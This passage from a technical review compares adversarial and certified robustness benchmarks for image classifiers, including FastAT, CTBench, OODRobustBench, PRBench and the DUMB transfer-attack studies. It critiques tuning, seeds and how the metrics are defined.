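Without these four, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet is 0.94. Pan and Yao's claim is therefore accurate for most methods, but a user who relied on CIFAR-10 alone could choose NuAT, which is the best fast method there but the worst on Tiny-ImageNet.

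NuAT's fall may have more to do with its settings than with the method. Pan tested a similar nuclear-norm penalty and found that a weight of 4.0 worked on CIFAR-10, at least in runs that didn't collapse, but gave only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Reducing the weight to 1.0 raised these scores to about 26% and 20%. NuAT itself did much better on Tiny-ImageNet in earlier experiments by LIET's developers, who include Pan and Yao. It scored 19.55% with the same network, though it again did badly on CIFAR-100. Putting the 19.55% into the benchmark's table would raise the correlation from 0.43 to 0.68.

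ELLE moves in the other direction, probably because one of its runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. Without that run, ELLE would rank about 13th on CIFAR-10 instead of last.

GAT and FGSM-PCO seem to have a different problem, which is that they gave up robustness for clean accuracy. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, which introduced FGSM-PCO, notes that catastrophic overfitting is especially common on complex tasks and with large networks, but FGSM-PCO's runs on Tiny-ImageNet were consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Its clean accuracy was 59.67% and GAT's was 57.33%, compared with 44.80% for LIET, so stronger penalties might move both methods closer to LIET. NuAT was poor on both measures, with only 26.63% clean accuracy.

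Pan later added N-AAER's Tiny-ImageNet score, which was missing from the benchmark paper. N-AAER penalises abnormal adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the original image. It averaged 8.74%, below even NuAT, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. Including it leaves the correlation at 0.42. The average and standard deviation fit two runs, one at about 17% and one near zero. If there were three runs, one must have scored about 22%, higher than any average in the benchmark, so the individual scores are worth checking.

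### How independent are the results?

The four methods that Pan and Yao helped to develop, LIET and the three based on universal perturbations, take four of the top six places among fast methods on every dataset. These places may well be deserved, since the four are newer than many of the other methods. But the benchmark uses the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, number of epochs and averaging rate as LIET's developers used in their own experiments, while some of the older methods were designed for different training settings. Pan and Yao's involvement in the CR attack matters less, because AutoAttack gives nearly the same ranking.

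Pan's latest method shows how much careful settings can matter. It combines a nuclear-norm penalty with a penalty on the squared difference between outputs. If validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than eight points below its best, the program resets the current weights to their average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% under AutoAttack without the reset, while all four scored between 50.19% and 50.61% with it. Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

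The method averages 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, about half a point above LIET each time. Pan tuned its penalty weights separately for each dataset but took LIET's scores from the benchmark without retraining it. On CIFAR-100, the weights Pan used for Tiny-ImageNet gave 26.10%, below LIET's 26.64%, and further tuning added about one point. LIET might gain as much from the same tuning, so the new method's lead is weak evidence that it is better.

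Teymourian and colleagues object that several fast methods need extensive tuning for each dataset and network, which defeats the purpose of fast training. They use one configuration throughout for SORA, their own method, and one for each rival, taken from earlier work. This is a useful test of how well methods work without tuning, but it too was run by a group testing its own method, and one member of the SORA team also helped develop ZeroGrad.

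A replication by people with no method in the table would be most useful if they retuned each method on validation images, ideally after asking its developers which hyperparameter ranges to search. NuAT should come first, because its score on Tiny-ImageNet has varied by more than nine points between experiments by overlapping teams. The replication should also use more seeds and report when the current weights collapse, even if the averaged weights do not. With ten runs, a method that collapses half the time would have less than one chance in a thousand of appearing stable. Larger networks would also be worth including, since FGSM-PCO's developers expect more collapses in them.

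## What changed when certified training was re-run in one codebase?

Every robust accuracy figure in the FastAT Benchmark comes from an attack, so it is an upper estimate. Certified training instead aims for models whose robustness a program can prove. Papers on certified training used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning, and often copied rivals' scores instead of re-running their methods. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained six certified methods in one codebase (a different Mao from the one behind EasyRobust). The newest methods lost most of their lead in certified accuracy at large perturbation budgets but kept most of it at small ones.

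### Bounding the loss from above

Adversarial training uses the loss at whatever point an attack finds. The worst loss within the budget is at least that high, so this minimises a lower bound on it. Certified training, in its original form, minimises an upper bound. A verifier calculates limits on the network's outputs that hold for every allowed change to the input, and training reduces the loss at the worst outputs within those limits. If those outputs still give the correct answer, no attack within the budget can succeed.

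Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a cheap way to calculate such limits. It replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an attacker can set each input anywhere from −1 to 1:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2.
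2. After ReLU, the range is 0 to 2.
3. Subtracting that from 2 gives a y between 0 and 2.

This proves that y is never negative, whichever of the infinitely many allowed inputs the attacker picks.

The final range is exact here, but IBP's ranges are usually too wide because it ignores that several neurons depend on the same inputs. If two neurons both compute x₁ + x₂, their difference is always zero. IBP uses only the range of each neuron, −2 to 2, and concludes that the difference lies between −4 and 4. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) gives an example in which this prevents IBP from proving that a network is robust. The wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one, but IBP can only show that it scores at most 0.6 above.

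These errors grow from layer to layer, so IBP training leads to weights that keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduces clean accuracy. Tighter bounds reduce the errors, but training on them has usually given worse results because the optimisation becomes harder.

### Mixing IBP with adversarial training

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small part of the allowed region. It runs PGD to find a harmful point, then computes IBP's ranges only for a box around that point. With a budget of 8/255 and a box ratio of 0.7, the box extends 5.6/255 in each direction from its centre. SABR shifts the box where necessary to keep it within the budget. A ratio of 0 would give ordinary PGD-AT, and a ratio of 1 would give IBP.

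The smaller box produces narrower ranges and constrains the network less, but the loss is no longer a proven upper bound because the worst change may lie outside the box.

MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define it as:

L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

L_PGD is the loss at the point PGD finds, and L_IBP is the loss at IBP's worst outputs. If these are 0.5 and 10, the mixed loss is 0.595 at α = 0.01 and 5.25 at α = 0.5. Mao and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results with α = 0.01 at a budget of 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues found that the best α isn't always the one that brings the mixture closest to the true worst loss, so users have to find it by trial.

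Using a surrogate during training doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a verifier still has to prove the finished network's robustness on each test image.

### What CTBench standardised

Mao and colleagues used the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, and the same main verifier, MN-BaB, for every method. They limited MN-BaB to 1,000 seconds per image. MN-BaB calculates tighter bounds than IBP. When these are inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases according to whether a particular ReLU outputs zero, and tries to prove each case separately. An image still undecided at the time limit counts as uncertified.

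A weak verifier can reverse a ranking, much as a weak attack can. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP used as a verifier certifies 54.22% of test images for the IBP-trained network and only 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network. With MN-BaB, the figures are 55.99% and 64.41%. The choice between strong verifiers matters much less. MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

CTBench tunes each method separately, which avoids the main objection to a shared recipe. It tunes the strength of an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute values of the model's weights), the balance between clean and robust loss, and method-specific settings such as α. Many models trained with previously published settings had overfitted, and a suitable L1 penalty reduced the overfitting.

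Mao and colleagues also found two faults in how earlier code handled the averages used in batch normalisation:

- **Statistics from partial batches.** When a batch doesn't fit in memory, a program can process it in pieces and add up the gradients. Earlier code normalised each piece by its own averages, so a batch of 128 images in four pieces had averages based on only 32 images each. CTBench calculates them for the full batch.
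- **Statistics that changed within one update.** Earlier code typically used stored averages for the attack and the robust loss, but the current batch's averages for the clean loss. A value of 3 becomes 2 after subtracting a stored average of 1, but becomes 1 after subtracting a current average of 2. The two losses therefore belonged to slightly different networks, and the trainer couldn't sensibly combine them. CTBench uses the current batch throughout.

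The effects of these repairs and of tuning are hard to separate, because the second repair made a new setting available to tune. One case suggests tuning mattered more. For IBP on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in CTBench, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

A test on a smaller network suggests the opposite. With identical settings, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% in CTBench and 81.81% in the code of De Palma and colleagues. But Mao and colleagues had tuned those settings in CTBench, their own code, so the test favours it.

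### Certified accuracy before and after

The table lists each method's published score, then its CTBench score. CROWN-IBP tightens IBP's bounds with linear approximations. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% → 55.99% | 34.97% → 35.28% | 17.87% → 19.82% |
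| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% → 57.11% | 33.38% → 32.59% | 17.93% → 22.14% |
| SABR | 62.84% → 63.61% | 35.13% → 35.34% | 20.46% → 20.96% |
| TAPS | 61.56% → 61.27% | 35.10% → 35.25% | 20.82% → 21.58% |
| STAPS | 62.98% → 64.21% | 34.65% → 35.11% | 22.16% → 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% → 64.41% | 35.44% → 35.41% | 26.09% → 27.73% |

Re-tuning removed most of MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy at large budgets but left most of it at small ones. The lead fell from 0.47 points to 0.13 at 8/255, and from 0.52 to 0.10 on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. It fell only from 10.39 to 8.42 at 2/255, and from 8.22 to 7.91 on Tiny-ImageNet.

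Even the remaining 0.13-point difference at 8/255 may be noise. Over three random seeds, IBP averaged 34.99% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points. STAPS, which ranked second from last in the table at that budget, had the highest average of the six methods, 35.32%.

MTL-IBP still has clearly higher clean accuracy than IBP at 8/255 (54.28% compared with 48.51%), which a ranking by certified accuracy alone would not show.

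Budget size may matter because the methods differ in how much they constrain the network. Mao and colleagues estimated how close IBP's ranges were to the true ones in each model. At small budgets, models with higher certified accuracy consistently had looser IBP ranges, so the newer methods seem to gain by constraining the network less. At large budgets, there was no clear relationship between certified accuracy and how loose the ranges were.

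Four of the thirty entries in the benchmark did not improve on the published certified accuracy:

- MTL-IBP on MNIST at 0.1 (98.38% to 98.37%)
- MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255
- TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255
- CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Only CROWN-IBP fell by more than 0.3 points. The published scores also had an advantage because they were the best of three seeds, according to Mao and colleagues, while CTBench's main results use one fixed seed. However, some improvements in certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, STAPS gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy but lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy.

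### Adversarially trained models in the same benchmark

CTBench also includes PGD-AT and EDAC, a more recent form of adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 results show what certification costs and what it provides:

| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 2/255 | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% |
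| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 8/255 | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

"About 0%" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the time limit. Ten images is a small sample, but the result was the same for all ten adversarially trained models across the five combinations of dataset and budget.

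An image may be robust even if the attempt to prove it fails, so the PGD-AT model's true robustness at 2/255 could be anywhere from about 0% to 72.41%. The MTL-IBP model's must lie between 64.41% and 67.69%. PGD-AT may well be more robust than MTL-IBP, and it is ten points more accurate on unaltered images, but MTL-IBP is still the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee.

At 8/255, MTL-IBP and PGD-AT are about equally accurate under attack, but this PGD-AT model is weak. The weight-averaged version in the FastAT Benchmark scored over 14 points higher under AutoAttack, on a different network but apparently at the same perturbation budget. EDAC is the fairer comparison, and it is more accurate than MTL-IBP by more than six points under attack and almost 25 points on clean images.

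### A second re-run found more room for tuning

After CTBench, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four of the methods again in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, with 300 trials per method for each dataset and budget. They used *CTRAIN*, their own library from RWTH Aachen University, and searched for the Pareto frontier between clean and certified accuracy instead of a single best configuration.

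The largest change was for SABR on Tiny-ImageNet. Its certified accuracy rose from 20.96% in CTBench to 28.86%, and its clean accuracy rose by ten points. The best MTL-IBP result listed is 30.67%, so MTL-IBP's lead over SABR fell from 6.8 points to 1.8. Most of the lead that MTL-IBP still had in CTBench was therefore due to tuning. CROWN-IBP also improved on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 57.11% to 60.94%.

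MTL-IBP still scored higher than plain IBP at 2/255, with best listed scores of 64.54% and 55.99% respectively. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found all four methods broadly comparable, and each contributed to the combined frontier.

They also criticise the field, including CTBench, for tuning on the test images. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every method's frontier at 2/255 was worse, so published certified accuracies are probably too high. The held-out images were a fifth of the training set, so the models may have had less data to learn from, which could explain part of the drop.

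The time limit also affects certified accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark of newer MTL-IBP networks in which a leading verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 checks undecided after 1,000 seconds. The limit seems to matter less for comparing methods, since reducing it to 100 seconds left Kaulen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 frontiers unchanged. The shorter limit also cut MTL-IBP's verification time at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

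Comparing methods on one network also leaves out any gains from changing the architecture. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists a published certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 for SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture without ReLUs. That is five points above MTL-IBP's CTBench score, with similar clean accuracy. SortNet was not re-run for that comparison, but a gap this large suggests that at 8/255 a new architecture may help more than another variation on the IBP loss.

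### Shared mistakes and distribution shift

The six certified methods tend to fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that the verifier could not certify 2,350 of the 10,000 test images for any of the six models. If failures were independent, about 35 images would be expected to fail for all six. The verifier certified 4,311 images for all six models, compared with 507 expected under independence.

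They suggest that each image has an intrinsic difficulty, and that training might improve if it started with easier images. It is unsurprising that the models' errors overlap more than independent errors would, since ordinary classifiers also tend to struggle with the same blurred or unusual pictures. But the overlap limits what a user could gain by combining several certified models.

Mao and colleagues also tested the MNIST models on fifteen corruptions absent from training, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. They scored each model by dividing its accuracy on the corrupted images by its accuracy on the originals. Certified training did better than standard training on many corruptions, especially local ones such as blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse on brightness. Compared with adversarial training, it did better on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with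 an added stripe. Models with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on corrupted images.

Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but the ratio is less suitable there because clean accuracy varies so much. A model that falls from 50% accuracy on clean images to 45% on corrupted ones has a higher ratio (0.9) than one that falls from 90% to 72% (0.8), even though the second model is far more accurate on the corrupted images.

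## Does robustness carry over to perturbations and attackers absent from training?

In most of the comparisons so far, the test attack resembles the training attack. It has the same norm and budget, starts from images of the same kind, and uses the gradients of the model under test. Real inputs can differ from this in four ways:

- An attacker may use another norm, a larger budget, or a change that no norm limits, such as warping the image.
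- The images may be blurred or foggy, or come from a different source.
- The change may be random noise, with no attacker behind it.
- The attacker may have no access to the model and have to prepare the attack on a substitute.

Adversarial training usually gives some protection against perturbations and attackers absent from training, but a method's score on the standard test predicts that protection well in only some cases.

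### Other budgets, norms and kinds of attack

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models in *OODRobustBench*. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves, mostly on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a single norm and budget. They tested the models against six attacks that ordinary adversarial training doesn't use. For CIFAR-10 models trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, two of the six were an L-infinity attack with a budget of 12/255 and an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. The other four don't use a norm of this kind. ReColor alters the image's colours, StAdv warps the image, and PPGD and LPA limit the change by a neural network's measure of visual similarity.

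For each attack, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line between the models' robust accuracy on the standard test and their robust accuracy under the new attack. R² measures how well the line fits, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). It was above 0.7 for other budgets and norms in every setting, but close to 0 for LPA and StAdv on CIFAR-10. Of the four attacks not defined by a norm, only ReColor was predicted well by the standard test. A method that does best at 8/255 will therefore probably do best at 12/255 too, but its accuracy at 8/255 is almost no help in predicting its accuracy on warped images.

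The level of protection also falls. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT had 49.4% robust accuracy on the standard test, but averaged 45.5% under the two norm-based attacks and 19.1% under the four attacks that aren't norm-based.

Training on unusual attacks can improve robustness to attacks without norms, but it can reduce robustness on the standard test. One model trained on perceptually limited attacks, with an added penalty called VR, averaged 55.0% under the four attacks without norms but only 29.4% on the standard test. Another model, trained on StAdv alone, averaged 9.5% under the four and had 0.1% on the standard test, so learning to resist warping doesn't carry over to much else. Both models used a ResNet-50, so the comparison with the PGD-AT model isn't controlled, but the gaps are probably too large to be explained by the difference in network.

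Training on several attacks together worked less well as a compromise than one might expect. A ResNet-50 trained on the average loss over L2, L-infinity, StAdv and ReColor attacks scored 39.9% on the standard test and 25.0% under four attacks not based on norms, even though it had trained on two of them, StAdv and ReColor.

One method, HE, is an exception. It ranked 70th on the standard test but third when Li and colleagues averaged its scores over new attacks and shifted images. The best comparison is with the PGD-AT model of Rice and colleagues, which uses the same network, a WRN-34-20. The two score almost the same on the standard test (53.8% and 53.5%), but under the six new attacks HE averages 46.2% and the PGD-AT model averages 27.8%.

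Li and colleagues treat HE as a promising direction, and it may be, but misleading gradients could produce the same result because most of the new attacks rely on gradients and there is no varied set of them comparable to AutoAttack. An adaptive attack on HE would test this with little effort.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Li and colleagues also tested robustness on images that differ from the training data. They used fifteen corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity, and four alternative image collections for each dataset. They then added adversarial perturbations to these images, within the same limit used in training. Each model needed 80 rounds of attack, too many for AutoAttack, so they used MM5, which runs about 32 times faster and gave similar results.

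On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for L-infinity models and 20 points for L2 models. On ImageNet, it fell by an average of 27 points for L-infinity models. Some changes caused larger drops on CIFAR-10, including fog (30 points) and altered contrast (32 points).

The models mostly kept the same ranking, with R² above 0.9 for most of the changes. Croce and colleagues had found the same correlation on variants of CIFAR-10, but with many fewer models. The exceptions included fog, contrast and noise. HAT, a variant of adversarial training, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, and fell from 22nd to 57th in the overall ranking. Some models trained with elaborate data augmentation had the same problem to a lesser degree.

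Li and colleagues conclude that progress on the standard test brings diminishing returns on shifted data, because the most robust models lose the most points. Their own linear trend suggests constant returns instead. Take the models at the top and bottom of their published CIFAR-10 table:

| Model | Standard test | Shifted images | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (BDM) | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 | 63% |
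| PreActResNet-18 (Wong and colleagues) | 43.3% | 25.3% | 18.0 | 58% |

The first model loses more points because it starts with a higher score. Between the two models, each extra point on the standard test comes with about 0.7 extra points on shifted images, and a straight-line relationship means that this gain doesn't shrink as standard scores rise.

The rate is still below one, which limits how high scores on shifted images can go. Extending the line between these two models to a perfect score on the standard test gives about 65% on shifted images. Li and colleagues did the same with a line fitted to all their models and got 66%, or 43% on ImageNet. Under fog on ImageNet, a gain of ten points on the standard test brought a gain of about one point. These ceilings are rough because the best model in the table scores 70.7% on the standard test, so extending the line to 100% goes far beyond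 the data. They are better read as estimates of what further progress with existing methods would achieve than as limits on new methods.

Users may be able to estimate robustness on photographs that have no labels. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer on attacked images, which requires no labels. Agreement on the original test set closely predicted agreement on a newer collection of similar photographs (R² of 0.99) and on images with impulse noise (R² of 0.95).

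Training for corruptions alone doesn't produce adversarial robustness. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's separate leaderboard for common corruptions, classified only 1.0% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Without an attack, it classified 83.5% of the shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 64.6% for the PGD-AT ResNet-18. Someone who worries about weather and blur but not about attackers should therefore probably not use adversarial training.

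Colour may be a particular weakness of adversarially trained models. *OODRobustBench* found that standard robustness predicts robustness to ReColor's deliberate colour changes, but *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarially fine-tuning ResNet-50s improved generalisation across structural variations but not across colour distributions. The two results are compatible, because a model can resist small colour changes to a photograph like those it was trained on without generalising to a dataset whose colours differ throughout.

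### Probabilistic robustness

Many systems face sensor noise rather than an attacker, and for them the share of harmful changes matters more than whether one exists. Probabilistic robustness measures this:

PR(x, ε) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn at random within the budget ε

Here f(x + δ) is the model's answer on the altered input and y is the correct label. The tester must choose a distribution for δ, such as uniform or Gaussian noise, and the result depends on that choice.

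The two-input classifier from the start of this report shows how far the measures can differ. It computes 2x₁ − x₂, answers "yes" to the input (0.4, 0.3) with a score of 0.5, and can be fooled at ε = 0.2. If x₁ and x₂ each change by a random amount, drawn independently and uniformly from −0.2 to 0.2, the possible changes form a square with an area of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The answer becomes "no" only in the corner where x₁ falls and x₂ rises by nearly the full amount. This corner is a triangle with perpendicular sides of 0.05 and 0.1, so its area is 0.0025, or 1/64 of the square. The probabilistic robustness is therefore 63/64, or 98.4%, even though an attacker would succeed every time.

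Random changes cancel out even more across thousands of pixels, so an undefended network can score well on probabilistic robustness. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had no robust accuracy under AutoAttack but a probabilistic robustness of 97.64% at 8/255.

### What PRBench compared

*PRBench* covers 229 models, seven datasets, ten architectures and, by its own count, 13 training methods. Besides adversarial training, these include methods aimed at random noise. The simplest, corruption training, adds one random perturbation to each training image. CVaR draws 20 perturbations and trains on the average of the highest losses among them. AT-PR is a hybrid that runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of wrong answers around it.

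The table gives some results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and 0.12 is nearly four times the training budget.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PR at 8/255 | PR at 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | about 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |
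| PGD-AT | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 27 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and usually beats methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the gain over ordinary training is only two points because there was little room for improvement, while at 0.12 the gain is almost 48 points.

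Adversarial training reliably protects against random noise, but whether it beats noise training depends on which images are counted. *PRBench* averages probabilistic robustness only over the images that a model already classifies correctly, so it excludes the 16% of unaltered images that PGD-AT gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues defend the exclusion on the grounds that a consistently wrong answer isn't meaningfully robust. That is a good reason to give the model no credit for those images. But Zaitang Li and colleagues (2024), whom they quote in support, say that a wrongly classified image should have a robustness of zero, which would keep it in the average.

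Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by its probabilistic robustness applies that rule. The results give the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after random noise:

| Training | Noise up to 8/255 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
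| PGD-AT | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

Under random noise, noise training leads PGD-AT by almost ten points at the training budget. PGD-AT catches up with the Gaussian version of noise training only at 0.12, and it takes ten times as long to train as the uniform version, which also draws one random change per image. Noise training looks like the better choice for someone who faces only random noise, unless the noise is very strong. Someone who also faces attackers is better off with adversarial training, because noise training gives a model almost no defence against them.

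Testing CVaR only with PGD-10 could give a misleading picture of its robustness to other attacks. Its robust accuracy was 41.79% under PGD-10, not far below PGD-AT's 50.86%, but 0.0% under the C&W attack, which uses a different loss.

### What KL-PGD separates

PGD-AT and TRADES make training examples differently and minimise different losses, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues added KL-PGD, which makes examples as TRADES does, by maximising the KL divergence, but trains on them with PGD-AT's loss.

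Switching from PGD-AT to KL-PGD changes only how training generates adversarial examples. It raises clean accuracy by 3.7 points and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6. Switching from KL-PGD to TRADES changes only the loss, which lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raises AutoAttack accuracy by 4.2. On this network, then, the robustness of TRADES comes from its loss, not its examples.

The same holds for the five vision transformers that *PRBench* tested on CIFAR-10. TRADES had higher AutoAttack accuracy than both PGD-AT and KL-PGD on all five. KL-PGD beat PGD-AT on two and lost on three, so how the adversarial examples were made had no consistent effect on worst-case robustness. KL-PGD had higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT on four of the five.

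Zhang and colleagues read the results more favourably and describe KL-made examples as more effective. They base this on a composite score that gives equal weight to clean accuracy, both kinds of robustness, training time and the gap between training and test performance. KL-PGD does well on that score largely because it keeps more clean accuracy. A complete version of the experiment would also train a model with the TRADES loss on examples made with cross-entropy.

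### The gap between training and test images

*PRBench* also measures how much robustness each method loses between training images and test images. For uniform noise at 8/255, the gap was 4.83 points for noise training, 3.9 for CVaR and 11.4 for PGD-AT. AT-PR is also designed for probabilistic robustness, but its gap was 11.69 points, so only the methods that train on random noise had the smaller gaps.

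These gaps can't come from the same average as the scores, because PGD-AT's probabilistic robustness on test images was 99.63%, which allows a gap of at most 0.37 points. The gap calculation presumably includes misclassified images, in which case much of the difference is ordinary overfitting in clean accuracy. The finding is still useful, but it doesn't mean that PGD-AT's resistance to noise disappears on new images.

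Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on how smoothly the training loss changes with the weights. In adversarial training, a small weight update can completely change the worst perturbation, so the gradient can jump. Noise training avoids these jumps because it averages over random perturbations. Their upper bound on the gap has a term for adversarial training that is absent for noise training. This term grows with the perturbation budget and doesn't vanish as the training set grows. An upper bound can't prove that the actual gap is larger for adversarial training, but the measured gaps agree with it.

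The theory also fits differences among adversarial training methods. PGD-AT's accuracy under PGD-20 was 25.0 points lower on test images than on training images. The gap was 16.1 points for TRADES and 8.4 for ALP, which penalises the squared distance between the model's outputs on original and altered images. Such penalties can make the loss smoother, but the bound implies that too large a penalty would make it less smooth.

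### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can train a substitute, alter images to fool it, and hope they also fool the target. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) classifies such attacks by whether the two models match in data source, architecture and class balance (the proportion of training images in each class). This gives eight cases, from C1, where all three match, to C8, where none do.

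Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, used the same cases to test adversarially trained targets. Their three tasks were telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one dataset from Bing and another from Google, and trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG11 networks on each at four levels of class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80. Each of the 24 combinations served as a substitute. Training each combination in ten ways, one ordinary and nine meant to add robustness, gave 240 targets per task.

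Seven of the thirteen attacks used a substitute model, and the other six were simple changes such as inverting the colours or blurring. The substitute-model attacks required 3 × 7 × 24 × 240 = 120,960 evaluations and the simple changes required 8,640, or 129,600 in total.

Their training was much milder than PGD-AT. Only a fifth of the training images were altered, and most strategies altered them in advance. Only the "adaptive" strategy attacked the model as it learned, with a budget that grew over time. On clean images, eight of the nine strategies changed the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.15%. The ninth, which mixed FGSM and PGD examples, lowered it by 4.26%.

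Marchiori and colleagues measure the benefit by the attack mitigation rate, the proportion by which training reduces an attack's success:

AMR = (success before − success after) / success before

If an attack's success falls from 50% to 10%, the rate is 80%. If its success rises from 2% to 3%, the rate is −50%, although the attack succeeds on only one more image in a hundred.

Adaptive training did best against strong attacks, often reducing their success by more than 60%, and by up to 96.69% on the bikes task. Training on adversarial examples from other architectures also did well, as did curriculum training, which uses FGSM examples generated in advance with increasing perturbation sizes. Training on simple image changes gave smaller but steadier gains, mainly against weak attacks.

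Adversarial training made the model more vulnerable in 20.53% of assessments. Nearly three-quarters of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before training. Failures were rare against attacks that had initially succeeded more than 80% of the time, with an average rate of only −2.72%. Most of the failures are therefore probably less serious than one would expect from the overall average of −35.89%. Curriculum training had the fewest failures, half as many as FGSM training, and adaptive training had the most severe, averaging −52.56%.

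Marchiori and colleagues report that failures were concentrated in C4 and C8, which they describe as having the highest rates. But their percentages are shares of all failures, and these two cases also contain the most pairs of models. With two data sources, three architectures and four balance levels, the number of pairs in each case follows from simple counting. Correcting for it gives approximate failure rates:

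| Case | What differs | Share of pairs | Share of failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nothing | 4.2% | 1.61% | 8% |
| C2 | Balance | 12.5% | 7.45% | 12% |
| C3 | Architecture | 8.3% | 10.84% | 27% |
| C4 | Architecture and balance | 25.0% | 32.00% | 26% |
| C5 | Data source | 4.2% | 2.17% | 11% |
| C6 | Data source and balance | 12.5% | 7.44% | 12% |
| C7 | Data source and architecture | 8.3% | 9.79% | 24% |
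| C8 | All three | 25.0% | 28.70% | 24% |

The failure rate is about a quarter when the architectures differ and about a tenth when they match, probably because attacks transfer poorly between architectures. When attacks have little success to begin with, a small increase in success produces a large negative rate. Data source and class balance make little difference.

Even C1, the "white-box" setting, is easier for the defender than a true white-box attack. The attacker always uses an ordinarily trained substitute, so in C1 the attack is computed on an undefended counterpart of the target. No attack in the study uses the gradients of an adversarially trained model. The results are informative about attackers who don't adapt to the defence, but they can't replace a test like AutoAttack.

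Data source may matter more in other applications. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors of manipulated faces in four of the eight cases. Adversarial training made the detectors more robust when attacker and defender used the same dataset, but some training strategies made them less robust when the datasets differed.

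## Do the same methods win outside image classification?

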